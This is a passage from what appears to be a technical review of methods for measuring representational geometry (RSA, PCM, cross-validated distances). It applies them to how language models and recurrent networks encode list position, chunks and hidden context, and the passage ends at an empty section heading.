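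The slot code depended on varied training data. The success rate of the swap fell to 44% when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens. A network without attention reached 100%, so the code does not require the transformer architecture.

The result has two limits as evidence about position in a sequence. Every prompt has the same layout, so the name in the first slot is always the first token and the name in the second slot the third. The heads could therefore be encoding each name's place in the whole prompt instead of its chunk index, and telling these apart would require chunks of unequal length. The study also has only two slots, and two points always lie on a line, so it can't show whether several slots would form a row or equidistant clusters.

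Li and Webb also ran a cross-condition test on a different task. The model saw an example of the pattern ABA or ABB and then had to complete two new tokens in the same way. The answer was the first new token under ABA and the second under ABB. For the probe, the two new tokens were always the same pair, in either order. A linear probe was trained on ABA prompts to identify which of the two was the answer, then tested on ABB prompts, and vice versa. It was always right in the last five of the 12 layers and always wrong in the first five, where it had learned which token came first rather than which was the answer. Unlike a score at chance, this 0% shows that the code for which token came first transfers perfectly between the two patterns.

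Li and Webb interpret the early-layer result as an abstract code for roles A and B, but the token's own embedding could explain it more simply, without any representation of role. The probe read the hidden state at the second new token, which always has role B. Since there are only two possible tokens, identifying the current one also identifies the one with role A. The late-layer result is more convincing because the answer depends on combining the order of the two tokens with the pattern.

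### A hidden rule that reverses

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a context variable that the model has to infer. They gave 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models a game with four nonsense words. Each word called for "left" or "right", and from time to time all four answers reversed without warning. A player who understands the structure needs to see only one reversed answer to switch the other three, while one who learns each word separately has to relearn all four.

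Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the second distinct word after a reversal. They then trained a classifier to tell the two contexts apart with some words and tested it with others. Using the concatenated hidden states of all the intermediate layers, the classifier was 85.0% accurate in sessions with inference and 75.4% accurate in those without. The parallelism score for context was 0.495 with inference and 0.407 without. The code for the words transferred between contexts with about 99% accuracy in both groups.

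These results support a code for context that generalises across words, especially in the later layers, but they don't establish the angle between the axes. Zeng and Wang describe the geometry as approximately orthogonal, yet both of their main measures can be high when the axes are not perpendicular. Their three-dimensional plots can't show the original angle either, because the method makes the plotted axes perpendicular. A parallelism score of 0.495 means that the context steps for different words are about 60 degrees apart on average, so even the successful sessions are far from a perfect grid.

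The link with inference is less clear than the difference between groups suggests. Just before each new word appeared, transfer for context was near 90% in sessions without inference and about 93% in sessions with it. A model can therefore have a context code that generalises and still fail to apply it to the next word. Part of the difference between the groups may also come from model size, because larger models showed inference more often and tended to have a clearer context code, and the significance tests shuffled sessions without keeping each model's sessions together.

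In one of two training experiments on cause and effect, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models to predict responses and outcomes in new games with new words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638. Training on the task therefore made the geometry more regular, even though the training objective had no term for geometry.

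In the other, Zeng and Wang trained only on geometry, with no reward for predicting the next token. The objective pushed the steps for context, response and outcome to be parallel across conditions. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the second word after a reversal rose from 45% to 63%. The gain was large when they applied the objective to middle or later layers and small for early ones.

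This is the study's best evidence that geometry affects behaviour, but the objective also gave the model information about the right answers, because it sorted hidden states by the true context and correct response to calculate the steps. Training with the same objective but shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from the parallel steps themselves. The objective rewards parallel steps but not right angles, so it favours additive codes in general rather than factorised ones specifically.

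The context is a state of the game that alternates between two values, no matter how many reversals came before, so none of this concerns position.

### Why a network might separate its variables

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when separate subspaces should appear. They suppose that several hidden processes run in parallel and jointly produce each token. To predict the next token, a model needs to track the probability of each hidden state, given the text so far.

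With two processes that can each be on or off, there are four joint states. Let the probability that the first is on be ½ + x, and the probability that the second is on be ½ + y. If the two are independent given the text, the probabilities of on-on, on-off, off-on and off-off form the vector

¼(1, 1, 1, 1) + ½x(1, 1, −1, −1) + ½y(1, −1, 1, −1) + xy(1, −1, −1, 1)

This is the same decomposition as before, with a mean, two perpendicular main effects and an interaction. The interaction's coefficient, xy, adds no information because it can be calculated from x and y, so a model can drop the interaction and use two dimensions instead of three. If the processes are correlated given the text, the coefficient is no longer xy, and dropping the interaction makes the predictions worse.

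The gap in size between the joint and factored codes grows quickly with the number of processes. For five processes that each vary in two dimensions, the joint code needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 10. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 120-dimensional hidden states on data from five such processes. The vocabulary had one arbitrary token for each of the 432 combinations of outputs, so the tokens themselves did not reveal the five parts. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the activations. The joint code would have needed 135 to reach that level. The result also held in wider models that had more than enough dimensions for the joint code.

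To test whether the subspaces were perpendicular, the researchers varied one process at a time, held the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately, but 12 when measured together. The two numbers would match if the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, so the separation is good but imperfect.

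Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the processes correlated given the text, so a factored code loses information. At every noise level, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later spread into additional dimensions. Shai and colleagues infer that transformers are biased towards factoring. The early drop could also reflect a more general preference for simple solutions, in which a network learns the large main effects before the smaller interaction, and the number of dimensions alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

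The hidden variables in these experiments are states of random processes rather than places in a list, and the models are tiny compared with pretrained language models. The theory still applies naturally to a chunked list with visible separators, such as K T B, R M F, L D S. Each letter advances only the position within the chunk, while each comma advances the chunk index and resets the position. Given the token, each count can update independently of the other. The position helps predict the next comma and the chunk index helps predict the end of the list, so tracking both would be useful for a model trained on many such lists.

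For the nine items, the joint code gives each item its own direction, which is the unstructured shape. Like the grid, the factored code uses separate subspaces for chunk and position, but the theory treats the three chunks as distinct states with no order, so they sit at the corners of a triangle, as do the three positions. Items 1 and 7 would be as far apart as items 1 and 4, whereas on the ordered grid the squared distance between items 1 and 7 would be four times that between items 1 and 4.

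## What changes when activations carry no measurement noise

Brain recordings differ each time a person sees the same picture or hears the same syllable, and much of RSA and PCM is designed to handle this variation. *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes deterministic networks, which map each input to one point, from stochastic networks, which map each input to a distribution of points. Brains are stochastic, and the variance of a neuron's responses to one stimulus is often larger than their mean.

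A language model produces the same activations each time it runs on the same input, apart from small numerical differences. These can appear because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend slightly on the order of addition. The remaining uncertainty in a study of a language model comes from the choice of prompts and models rather than from measurement.

### How noise inflates distances

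Suppose the true activity patterns for two items differ by the vector δ, and a researcher records them over P channels, such as neurons or sensors. Each recording adds independent noise with variance σ² to every channel. The recorded patterns then differ by δ + η, where η is one item's noise minus the other's. Variances of independent quantities add, so each entry of η has variance 2σ². The squared distance between the recorded patterns is

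|δ + η|² = |δ|² + 2δ·η + |η|²

The middle term averages zero, because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. The last term can't be negative, and it averages 2Pσ². Therefore

expected squared distance = |δ|² + 2Pσ²

With a true squared distance of 4, 100 channels and σ² = 0.05, the expected estimate is 4 + 2 × 100 × 0.05 = 14. Two identical patterns would have an expected estimate of 10. Averaging n recordings of each pattern divides the bias by n, so four recordings bring the first estimate down to 6.5.

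Equal noise adds the same amount to every distance, as an unstructured component would, but unequal or correlated noise distorts the shape. If a researcher discards more trials for item 9 and its noise variance doubles, distances to item 9 gain 15 instead of 10. If the noise in neighbouring items has a correlation of 0.15, distances between neighbours gain only 8.5, so neighbours look closer relative to other pairs than they are. This correlation caused the bias towards a chunk-like hypothesis that Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues found in their simulations of pure noise.

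Cross-validated distances remove the bias by using two independent recordings. The researcher multiplies the difference between the items in the first recording by the difference in the second:

(δ + η₁)·(δ + η₂) = |δ|² + δ·η₁ + δ·η₂ + η₁·η₂

All three noise terms average to zero because η₁ and η₂ are independent. In the example, the expected estimate is now 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the true distance were zero, about half of the estimates would be negative. When Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues used cross-validated distances in the same simulations, the results favoured each hypothesis half the time. Cross-validation also increases the variance of the estimates. With M recordings, the part that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two recordings and 1.11 for ten.

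If the second recording is a copy of the first, η₁ equals η₂ and the product is |δ + η|², the ordinary squared distance. Running a language model twice on the same prompt gives this result because the activations carry no measurement noise. Any other unwanted contribution is the same in both runs, so repeating the prompt can't remove it.

### Letters in place of noise

In a chunked list, the main unwanted contribution comes from the letters. Averaging the hidden states over many lists still leaves some trace of the particular letters used. Let T be the variance of the hidden state at one place from list to list, summed over all its dimensions. If the variation at two places is independent, the expected squared distance between their averages over n lists is

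true squared distance + 2T/n

For example, take a pure cluster geometry with a squared distance of 1 between chunks. If T is 500 and the researcher uses 1,000 lists, every squared distance increases by 1, so items in the same chunk appear to be 1 apart and items in different chunks 2 apart. Pearson correlation can't distinguish the resulting table from a pure cluster, and the table's apparent code for individual places comes entirely from leftover letters.

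The variation is also unlikely to be independent, because the hidden states of neighbouring tokens probably vary together from list to list. It would then add less to the distances between neighbours than to the distances between far-apart places, which would make any geometry look more like a chain.

Cross-validation solves both problems if the two halves of the data contain different lists. The researcher calculates the difference in activations between the same two places in the list for each half, then multiplies the two differences. The effect of the letters in one half is unrelated to their effect in the other, so it averages out.

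The number of items also affects measures that compare one network with another. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues show is equivalent to their whitened cosine when it uses ordinary, biased distances and assumes equal, independent noise. Suppose two unrelated networks each place K items at random in P dimensions. Their CKA is then approximately

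1/(1 + K/P)

With 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.998 for 9 items, 0.98 for 100 and 0.50 for 4,096. Nine random points in that many dimensions are nearly equidistant in both networks, so the two tables of distances match. A high CKA between two language models on a nine-item list is therefore no evidence that they share a code for position.

### Whitening without a noise covariance

Brain researchers often whiten the channels before they calculate distances. This transforms the activity patterns so that the noise is equally large in every direction. (It is separate from the whitening of the distances themselves.) If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise across channels, the squared distance after whitening is

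δΣ⁻¹δᵀ

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions with little noise. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, prove that its cross-validated version is unbiased. They estimate Σ from the residuals, the part of the recordings that remains after subtracting the estimated response to each condition. This estimate has no inverse when there are more channels than time points, so they shrink it towards its diagonal, typically reducing the covariances between channels by about 40%.

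Repeating a prompt in a language model gives the same activations each time, so the residuals are zero. The noise covariance Σ is then a matrix of zeros and has no inverse. Shrinking Σ toward its diagonal doesn't help, because the diagonal is also zero. A researcher could estimate Σ from rounding errors instead, but its inverse would then give the most weight to the directions in which the computer happens to round most consistently.

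Some other measures fail for the same reason. Duong and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, becomes infinite for any two distinct points. Without noise, every pair of different items is perfectly distinguishable, so we can't use distinguishability to tell which pairs are closer. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, reduces to the Euclidean distance between the points.

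Whitening by the covariance across lists measures how well a linear decoder could distinguish the places despite the changing letters, rather than how the model arranges them. It can also change the angle between two codes. Suppose a step to the next chunk is (1, 0) and a step in within-chunk position is (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If the changing letters cause variances of 2 and 1 in the two dimensions, with a covariance of 1, whitening makes the steps perpendicular. A claim that chunk index and within-chunk position have perpendicular axes should therefore rest on the original hidden states.

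### A noise ceiling of one

Even the true hypothesis will not match a noisy table of distances perfectly. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* uses the term "noise ceiling" for the correlation the true hypothesis should reach. Since nobody knows the true hypothesis, the toolbox estimates upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. The upper bound correlates each person's table with the average of everyone's, which gives too high a value because the average contains that person's own noise. The lower bound leaves that person out of the average.

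*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) compared the geometry of EEG recordings from people viewing photographs of Berlin streets with 17 sets of features, mostly from pretrained vision models. The best set reached 51% of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, the closest match possible given measurement noise, so noise alone can't explain the imperfect match.

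The noise ceiling measures only how well participants agree, and a flaw in the study design can increase that agreement. Everyone in the Berlin study saw the same photographs in the same two blocks. A table that only separated the blocks scored 78% of the ceiling's lower estimate until Tan and Deng subtracted each block's average pattern.

In a language model, a second run produces the same table of distances as the first, so both estimates are 1. If the factorised hypothesis has a correlation of 0.9 with the distances, the shortfall of 0.1 comes from the hypothesis, not the measurement. This need not count heavily against the hypothesis, because the misfit can come from a slight bend in an axis, commas between the letters, or letters that did not average out. Almost any simple hypothesis will fall short of 1 in a network with thousands of dimensions, so it is more useful to compare hypotheses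 and see which pairs of items each one fits poorly.

A more informative ceiling comes from comparing sets of lists instead of people. The agreement between tables from two sets of lists shows how well any hypothesis about position could do with that many lists. Agreement between separately trained models shows how much of the geometry they share.

### PCM with nothing to call noise

PCM scores a hypothesis by the likelihood of the activations under it, and models their covariance as sG + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance. The chain's matrix G has only one direction of variation among the nine items, so the predicted variance in the other eight directions is σ² alone. The same is true of seven directions for the grid and six for the cluster.

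Suppose one unit's activations stray from the chain by 0.1 in one of the eight directions. Leaving out a constant, this contributes

−½ log σ² − 0.1²/(2σ²)

to the log-likelihood. The contribution is 1.8 when σ² is 0.01, −45 when it is 0.0001, and about −5,000 when it is 0.000001. As σ² approaches zero, so does the likelihood of any activity profile that is not exactly on the line. For a profile exactly on the line, the likelihood grows without limit. A researcher who sets σ² to zero because the model is deterministic would therefore reject a nearly perfect chain.

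Fitting σ² avoids the collapse but changes what σ² means. For the chain, the best-fitting σ² is the average squared activation in the eight remaining directions, which measures misfit in a network without noise. The matrix σ²I also has the same form as the unstructured shape, so a model described as "chain plus noise" is a mixture of chain and unstructured geometry.

Brain researchers can separate noise from an unstructured code because only the noise changes between recordings. With only one averaged pattern per item, PCM can't separate them. *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, which set out an early version of PCM, treats the pattern from each trial as an independent sample. A researcher could do the same with a language model by entering the hidden states from each list into PCM separately. The noise term would then describe variation between lists,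 and the unstructured shape could have its own component.

Units that vary together also inflate PCM's evidence. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues give a formula for the effective number of channels,

(trace Σ)² / trace(Σ²)

The effective number of dimensions is 4,096 if all 4,096 dimensions are independent and equally variable, but only 4 if one direction carries half of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly. As a rough guide, the gain of 4,900 log-likelihood units in the earlier example would shrink to about 5 in the second case.

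The likelihood can still serve as a score if its uncertainty comes from a source other than measurement noise. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues point out that testing likelihoods across people accounts for their extra variability, but that interpreting them directly requires caution. In *Variational representational similarity analysis*, Friston, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2019) developed a Bayesian version of RSA and PCM that assesses the evidence within each person, then infers which patterns are consistent across people. Separately trained models could replace people in such an analysis, but the evidence within each model would still depend on how its dimensions vary together.

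### What to vary instead

Each source of variation supports a different claim.

| What the researcher varies | What the result can extend to |
|---|---|
| Letters in the list | Other lists made in the same way |
| Which letter goes in which place | Places, separately from particular letters |
| Wording of the instructions | Other wordings of the same kind |
| Random seed for training | Other models trained by the same procedure |
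| Pretrained model | Other models of the kinds sampled |

The easiest of these controls is to rotate the letters through the places. With nine letters and nine rotations, every letter appears once in every place, so the direct effect of its identity cancels exactly, not just on average. A letter's effect on its neighbours cancels less completely because rotation keeps most neighbours together, so the researcher also needs to use different orders.

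Using more lists can't make up for using only one wording of the instruction. Schütt and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with people and stimuli. They created two hypotheses that did equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments with small samples of those stimuli. By chance, one hypothesis usually did slightly better on the sample. Tests that allowed only for differences between people treated this chance difference as real. Their false-positive rate, which should have been 5%, rose with the number of people and reached 60% with 40 people. Similarly, testing 10,000 lists under one instruction would give a very precise estimate of a geometry that might disappear under another instruction.

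Brain studies already make this distinction. Tan and Deng tested whether a result would hold for new viewers by using significance tests across people, and whether it would hold for new streets by resampling the scenes.

Resampling two factors at once, such as lists and wordings, overestimates the variance of a result unless it is corrected. Schütt and colleagues split the variance into one part for each factor and a third part for noise and the interaction between the factors. Resampling both factors counts the third part three times. If the three parts are 1, 2 and 3, the true variance is 6, but resampling both factors gives 12. Resampling one factor at a time gives 4 and 5. Their correction doubles the sum of these two variances and subtracts the variance from resampling both, which gives 2(4 + 5) − 12 = 6. The correction still matters without measurement noise because the factors may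 still interact, with some lists producing a different geometry under some wordings.

Different training runs are harder to obtain, and they can disagree for reasons unrelated to the task. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained on separate noisy data sets and derived the agreement between two simple linear networks from the ratio of training examples to input dimensions. When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation between what the networks learn is 0.17 at a ratio of one half, falls to zero at one, and rises to 0.5 at two and 0.91 at eleven.

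Nonlinear networks trained on real images showed a similar dip, and better performance did not always mean closer agreement. None of these networks was a language model, and the largest models may behave differently. Still, if two training runs produce different geometries for a list, the amount and quality of their training data could explain the difference.

Pretrained models are not a random sample either. Models of different sizes in the same family share an architecture and most of their training data, so four models from each of three families provide far fewer than 12 independent cases.

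### Resampling lists, not distances

A researcher can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would change with new lists. The researcher draws lists at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, then recalculates the nine averages, the 36 distances and the fit of each hypothesis. Both steps are repeated many times. To compare the chain with the grid, the researcher tracks the difference between their scores.

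Resampling the 36 distances directly would be much faster, but it doesn't simulate a new experiment. A new set of letters would change all nine averages, and each average affects eight distances. Resampling the distances individually treats them as independent, which usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

Schütt and colleagues resample the conditions and drop the distances between two copies of the same condition. This works when the conditions are a sample from a larger population, as pictures are. In their simulations, it gave accurate estimates with 40 or more conditions. The nine places in a list are the complete set, and drawing nine of them with replacement leaves out about three on average, often breaking up a chunk. Keeping all nine places and resampling the lists makes more sense.

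A researcher who cross-validates the distances should split the lists into halves before resampling within each half. Otherwise, the same list could end up in both halves, and its letters would bias the distances again.

### A fair null for ordered items

The test that shuffles item labels assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that without the hypothesised structure, any item could equally well have had any other item's pattern. This is reasonable for unrelated pictures but false for positions in a list, because hidden states can drift steadily along the text for reasons unrelated to chunks. Shuffling destroys this drift along with the chunks, so the test can't show which of the two produced the match.

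A better null than shuffling the labels keeps the items in order and moves the boundaries between chunks. Nine places can form three consecutive groups in 28 ways, such as 4, 1 and 4 or 2, 3 and 4. For a perfect chain, calculation shows that 18 of the other divisions match the distances better than three groups of three, so the p-value for the real chunks is 19/28, or 0.68. Shuffling the labels on the same data gives 0.004. For a pure cluster geometry, the real division matches best and the p-value is 1/28, or 0.036, the smallest the test can give for nine items in three chunks. A list of 12 items in four chunks has 165 possible divisions, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.006.

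The difference between two hypotheses' scores over resampled lists can be used to assess whether one fits the data better than the other. Neither kind of shuffle tests this. According to the toolbox, shuffling labels simulates the case where both hypotheses are unrelated to the data, but the relevant null is that both are equally related to it.

Tan and Deng also check every comparison on the recordings from just before each scene appeared, where any match must come from the method or the design. A language model has no equivalent period, because its hidden states before the list are the same for all nine places. The closest substitute is probably an untrained copy of the model, which has the same architecture and is given the same prompts but has learned nothing about lists.

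### The case for noise-free networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a good place to test neuroscientists' tools. Researchers can observe every unit at once and change any activation or connection. If an analysis suggests how a network performs a task, they can run the exact experiment needed to test it, which is rarely possible in a brain. They also can't explain away a tool's failure by blaming an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay thinks a network needn't work like a brain for this purpose, as long as it doesn't violate the tool's assumptions.

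Simulations by Schütt and colleagues support this. They generated artificial brain scans from one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, by averaging nearby units and adding noise. Because they knew which layer had produced the data, they could count how often their method chose another one. With the corrected resampling of both people and images, a wrong layer performed significantly better than the true one in only 0.3% of simulations.

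Without measurement noise, noise whitening and the usual reading of σ² in PCM violate Lindsay's condition about assumptions. Euclidean distances and regressions on them still meet it, and they work better because noise no longer biases the distances and the noise ceiling is known. A researcher could make the other tools meet the condition by adding artificial noise to the hidden states, as Schütt and colleagues did. This helps test whether an analysis would recover a known geometry from brain data. It is less useful for learning about the language model, because the result would depend on how much noise the researcher chose to add.

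Measuring activations exactly also doesn't show whether their geometry matters to the network's function. Lindsay cites work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues on recurrent networks, in which features unrelated to a network's function influenced its representational geometry. The networks' dynamics (how their activity changed over time) gave more consistent evidence about what they computed.

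## Where a transformer keeps the sequence

Xie and colleagues could describe a monkey's memory of a sequence as a sum because one state of its prefrontal cortex seemed to contain every item. A recurrent network must also hold every item in one state, since it carries only its current state forward. A transformer's attention can still reach the earlier tokens, so a researcher may not find the whole list in any one hidden state, even if the model can reproduce the list perfectly.

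### Two ways to remember four letters

Suppose a recurrent network reads K, T, B, R and may have to report any of them later. Leaving out the nonlinear part, each step is

new state = W · old state + code for the new letter

where W is a matrix learned in training. After R, the state is

code(R) + W code(B) + W² code(T) + W³ code(K)

This is a sum over items, like the one for the monkeys. The network can recover all four letters if each multiplication by W moves the older letters into directions that the newer ones don't use.

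A transformer produces a separate hidden state at each letter. The table shows the least that each network needs to store.

| After reading | Recurrent network's only state | Transformer's hidden state at that letter |
|---|---|---|
| K | K | K, first |
| T | T, K | T, second |
| B | B, T, K | B, third |
| R | R, B, T, K | R, fourth |

If the model is then asked for the second letter, an attention head can retrieve it. The head scores each letter by the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from that letter, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the letters' value vectors. If T scores 4 and the other letters score 0, T gets 95% of the weight and the others get 1.7% each.

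Suppose a model reads a list of letters in which T is second and R is last, and is then asked for the second letter. Until the question arrives, the model doesn't need to store T in its activations at any token after T. A probe for the second letter could therefore fail at R, and at a full stop after R, even if the model always answers correctly. So a missing sequence code at the last token doesn't show that the model has lost the order.

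Real transformers probably fall between these extremes. Previous-token heads would add some of B to the hidden state at R, and a model could learn to gather a summary of the list at a punctuation mark.

### Three places to look

A researcher can read the hidden state at each item, the hidden state at a later token that stands in for the delay period of a brain study, or the vectors inside individual attention heads. The same geometric shape means something different depending on which of these the researcher reads.

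| Where | Chain | Cluster | Factorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at each item | The item carries a running count | The item carries only its group | The item carries its group and its position separately |
| State at a later token | A letter's code changes steadily with its place | A letter's code depends only on its group | A letter's code changes separately with group and position |
| Keys of an attention head | The head can select by overall place | The head can select a group but not a position in it | The head can select by group and position |

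Averaging the hidden states over many random lists gives nine points at the items, one per place, but only one point at the full stop. To recover the places from the full stop, a researcher has to estimate the effect of each letter in each place, as Xie and colleagues did for locations and ranks. With 20 possible letters and nine places, that means estimating 180 patterns instead of nine.

A single state also can't store a list by adding letter codes to position codes. "K first, T second" would give K + first + T + second, which is the same total as for "T first, K second". Letter and position have to interact, for example by giving each position its own subspace for letters, as in the monkeys. When each letter has its own token, adding the letter and position codes is enough, because the codes for different letters are never added together. An additive grid at the item tokens therefore gives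 no reason to expect one at the full stop.

A flat grid of keys also limits which items an attention head can pick out, because the dot product with any query changes steadily along each axis, so the highest score always falls on a corner. In the list K T B, R M F, L D S, a head could pick out K, B, L or S but not M, the second letter of the second group. On a straight chain, it could pick out only the first or last letter. Real models are less restricted, because the normalisation before attention can bend these shapes and rotary position embedding adds its own position information.

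The problem disappears if the three chunks sit at the corners of one triangle and the three positions at the corners of another, as in Shai and colleagues' theory. Suppose a matching chunk and a matching position each add 4 to the score. M then gets 93% of the weight, and the four letters that share its chunk or its position get 1.7% each. These keys would work better for recall than keys arranged in an ordered grid.

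Value vectors determine what a later token receives. Pink and colleagues found the running position in these vectors, and one head copied it to the later token only when the question repeated a passage. Before then, the later tokens might have shown no trace of it.

Some information seems to persist from token to token. An exploratory, informal analysis of one layer of Gemma-2-2B found about 31 directions, out of 2,304, along which activations changed unusually slowly. Activations along a typical direction in their span stayed correlated for about 25 tokens, compared with one token for a random direction. The slow directions mostly seemed to track the style, subject and formatting of web pages. A chunk index also changes slowly, but the analysis did not look for one, and steady information about a document does not record the order of its items.

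### Subspaces for age

Recurrent networks are useful for studying storage in a single state because they have to store sequences that way. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) used n-back tasks, which involve judging whether each item in a stream matches the one n steps earlier. An image-recognition network passed pictures of objects to a recurrent network, which compared each picture's location, identity or category with that of the picture one, two or three steps back. They tested a plain recurrent network and two types with gates, which control how much of the old state survives each step. All three exceeded 90% accuracy on familiar objects seen from new angles.

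Three schemes could keep the pictures in a sequence apart. With fixed slots, the second picture goes into a second subspace and stays there. With subspaces for age, every new picture enters the same subspace and moves to another as it gets older. In the third scheme, pictures also move as they age, but each one has its own series of subspaces.

To test for fixed slots, Lei and colleagues trained decoders on the network's state when a picture appeared and tested them on later states. The decoders did poorly, so the code for a picture had changed. Decoders trained on the arrival of one picture worked almost as well on the arrival of others, which favours subspaces for age over the third scheme. The change from one step to the next was well described by a rotation, and swapping the rotations of two pictures of the same age reduced accuracy only slightly.

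Exchanging the rotations for two different ages of one picture did not work, but this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the transformation changes over time. Each rotation was fitted to at most eight decoder directions in a space of 256 or 512 dimensions, so its effect on most other directions is arbitrary. A network that applied exactly the same rotation at every step could also fail this test.

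They also report that a picture's code partly returned to its original form when the network had to respond. The new picture may explain this, because on match trials it shares the relevant property with the old one. A decoder that reads the most recent picture would therefore give the right answer for both.

The main result is convincing, but it may depend on the task. N-back requires knowing how long ago an item appeared, so a code for age is useful, whereas a chunk index gives position from the start. Xie and colleagues' decoders transferred between two-item and three-item sequences, which suggests that the monkeys' code also represented position from the start. A network trained to recall lists in order might learn a similar code.

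### Recalling a list of nouns

An early test of list memory in language models, *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022), used only the models' predictions. In its short stories, Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The test compared the two lists by surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. For ten unrelated nouns, GPT-2's surprisal on the second list fell to 2% of its level on the first when the list was repeated exactly, to 58% when the nouns came in a new order, and only to 96% when they were new.

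An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, did much worse. After a break of 26 tokens, its surprisal fell by only about 5%, and only when the nouns belonged to one category. The order of the nouns made little difference. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM kept the gist of the list, while the transformer could retrieve individual words.

GPT-2 had also seen much more text than the LSTM. In a transformer trained on the same text as the LSTM, surprisal was 88% of the original level for the exact list and 92% for the reordered one, so much of the gap between GPT-2 and the LSTM comes from training. Attention was still essential to GPT-2's recall. Shuffling the rows of its query and key matrices raised surprisal for a repeated list of related nouns from 3% to 90% of the original level, and the order of the nouns no longer mattered.

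A model can be sensitive to order without encoding position, because an induction head can predict every noun except the first from the one before it. The surprisal ratios excluded the first noun.

Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) did include the first noun in a follow-up, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on lists of three nouns. In the 70-million-parameter model, repetition reduced surprisal by 62% for the first noun and 95% for the last. They attribute the difference to growing evidence that the list is repeating, but copying from one noun to the next would produce the same pattern. In the larger models, recall emerged abruptly after about 1 billion of the 300 billion training tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion.

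*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a model of human memory in which recalling an item brings back its context, which then cues nearby items. This also produces ordered recall without a stored table of positions. A prompt that tests for such a table should ask for the fifth noun without mentioning the fourth.

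### Interference at the point of use

Later work has paid more attention to how recall fails. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) studies proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained models hold several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than simply copying the relevant one. A two-layer transformer, however, can learn to solve the same tasks perfectly. If pretrained models do overlap items this way, the state at a later token may resemble the sum in the monkeys' cortex more than the four-letter example suggests.

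In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) asked whether models fail because attention misses the target or because other items interfere after attention has found it. Gong gave 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, an n-back task with letters, including lures that repeated a letter from the wrong distance. On 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures one step away from the target, but to 4% of other non-matches.

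When a model missed a true match, its five most important heads usually still attended to the target. In the typical model, they attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses at 2-back and 7% at 3-back. At 2-back, a linear probe on the hidden state at the current letter separated matches from lures almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), while the model's own answers reached 0.63. The model therefore hardly used the information its hidden state contained about the distance to the earlier letter. This information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output, so a test at the last layer could have missed it.

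Gong then tried to repair the models. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero at chance, by a median of only 0.05. Removing half the letter-identity signal from every earlier item except the target raised d′ by 0.60, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

These results support interference, but they don't show that the models find the target by position. On a true match, the target is the place where the current letter appeared before, so a head that attends to repeated letters will attend to the target. The heads attended to the target on only about 25% of correctly answered non-matches, and on lure errors they usually attended to a neighbouring item instead. Gong accepts that the heads select items by content.

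The repair is also hard to interpret because blurring a lure's letter stops such a head from finding the lure. Part of the benefit could come from better-directed attention rather than cleaner readout. The procedure also gives the model information about which item is the target, so Gong offers it only as a causal test.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception to the claim about attention, since its top heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Gong cautions that the account of individual heads may not extend beyond 14 billion parameters, but these figures suggest it already fails at that size. The gap between the probe and the model's answers remained in this model.

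Gong explains why a small transformer needs more than one layer to test whether the current letter matches the one n steps back. A head with fixed weights outputs an average of letters, and a linear readout of an average can't test whether two letters are equal. With two layers, the first can copy the letter from n steps back into the current token, and the second can compare the two. Two-layer models trained from scratch no longer got worse as n increased, if their position codes could single out the right distance. The letters stayed at their own tokens, and the model only had to copy the one it needed for the comparison.

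### Models with a fixed-size state

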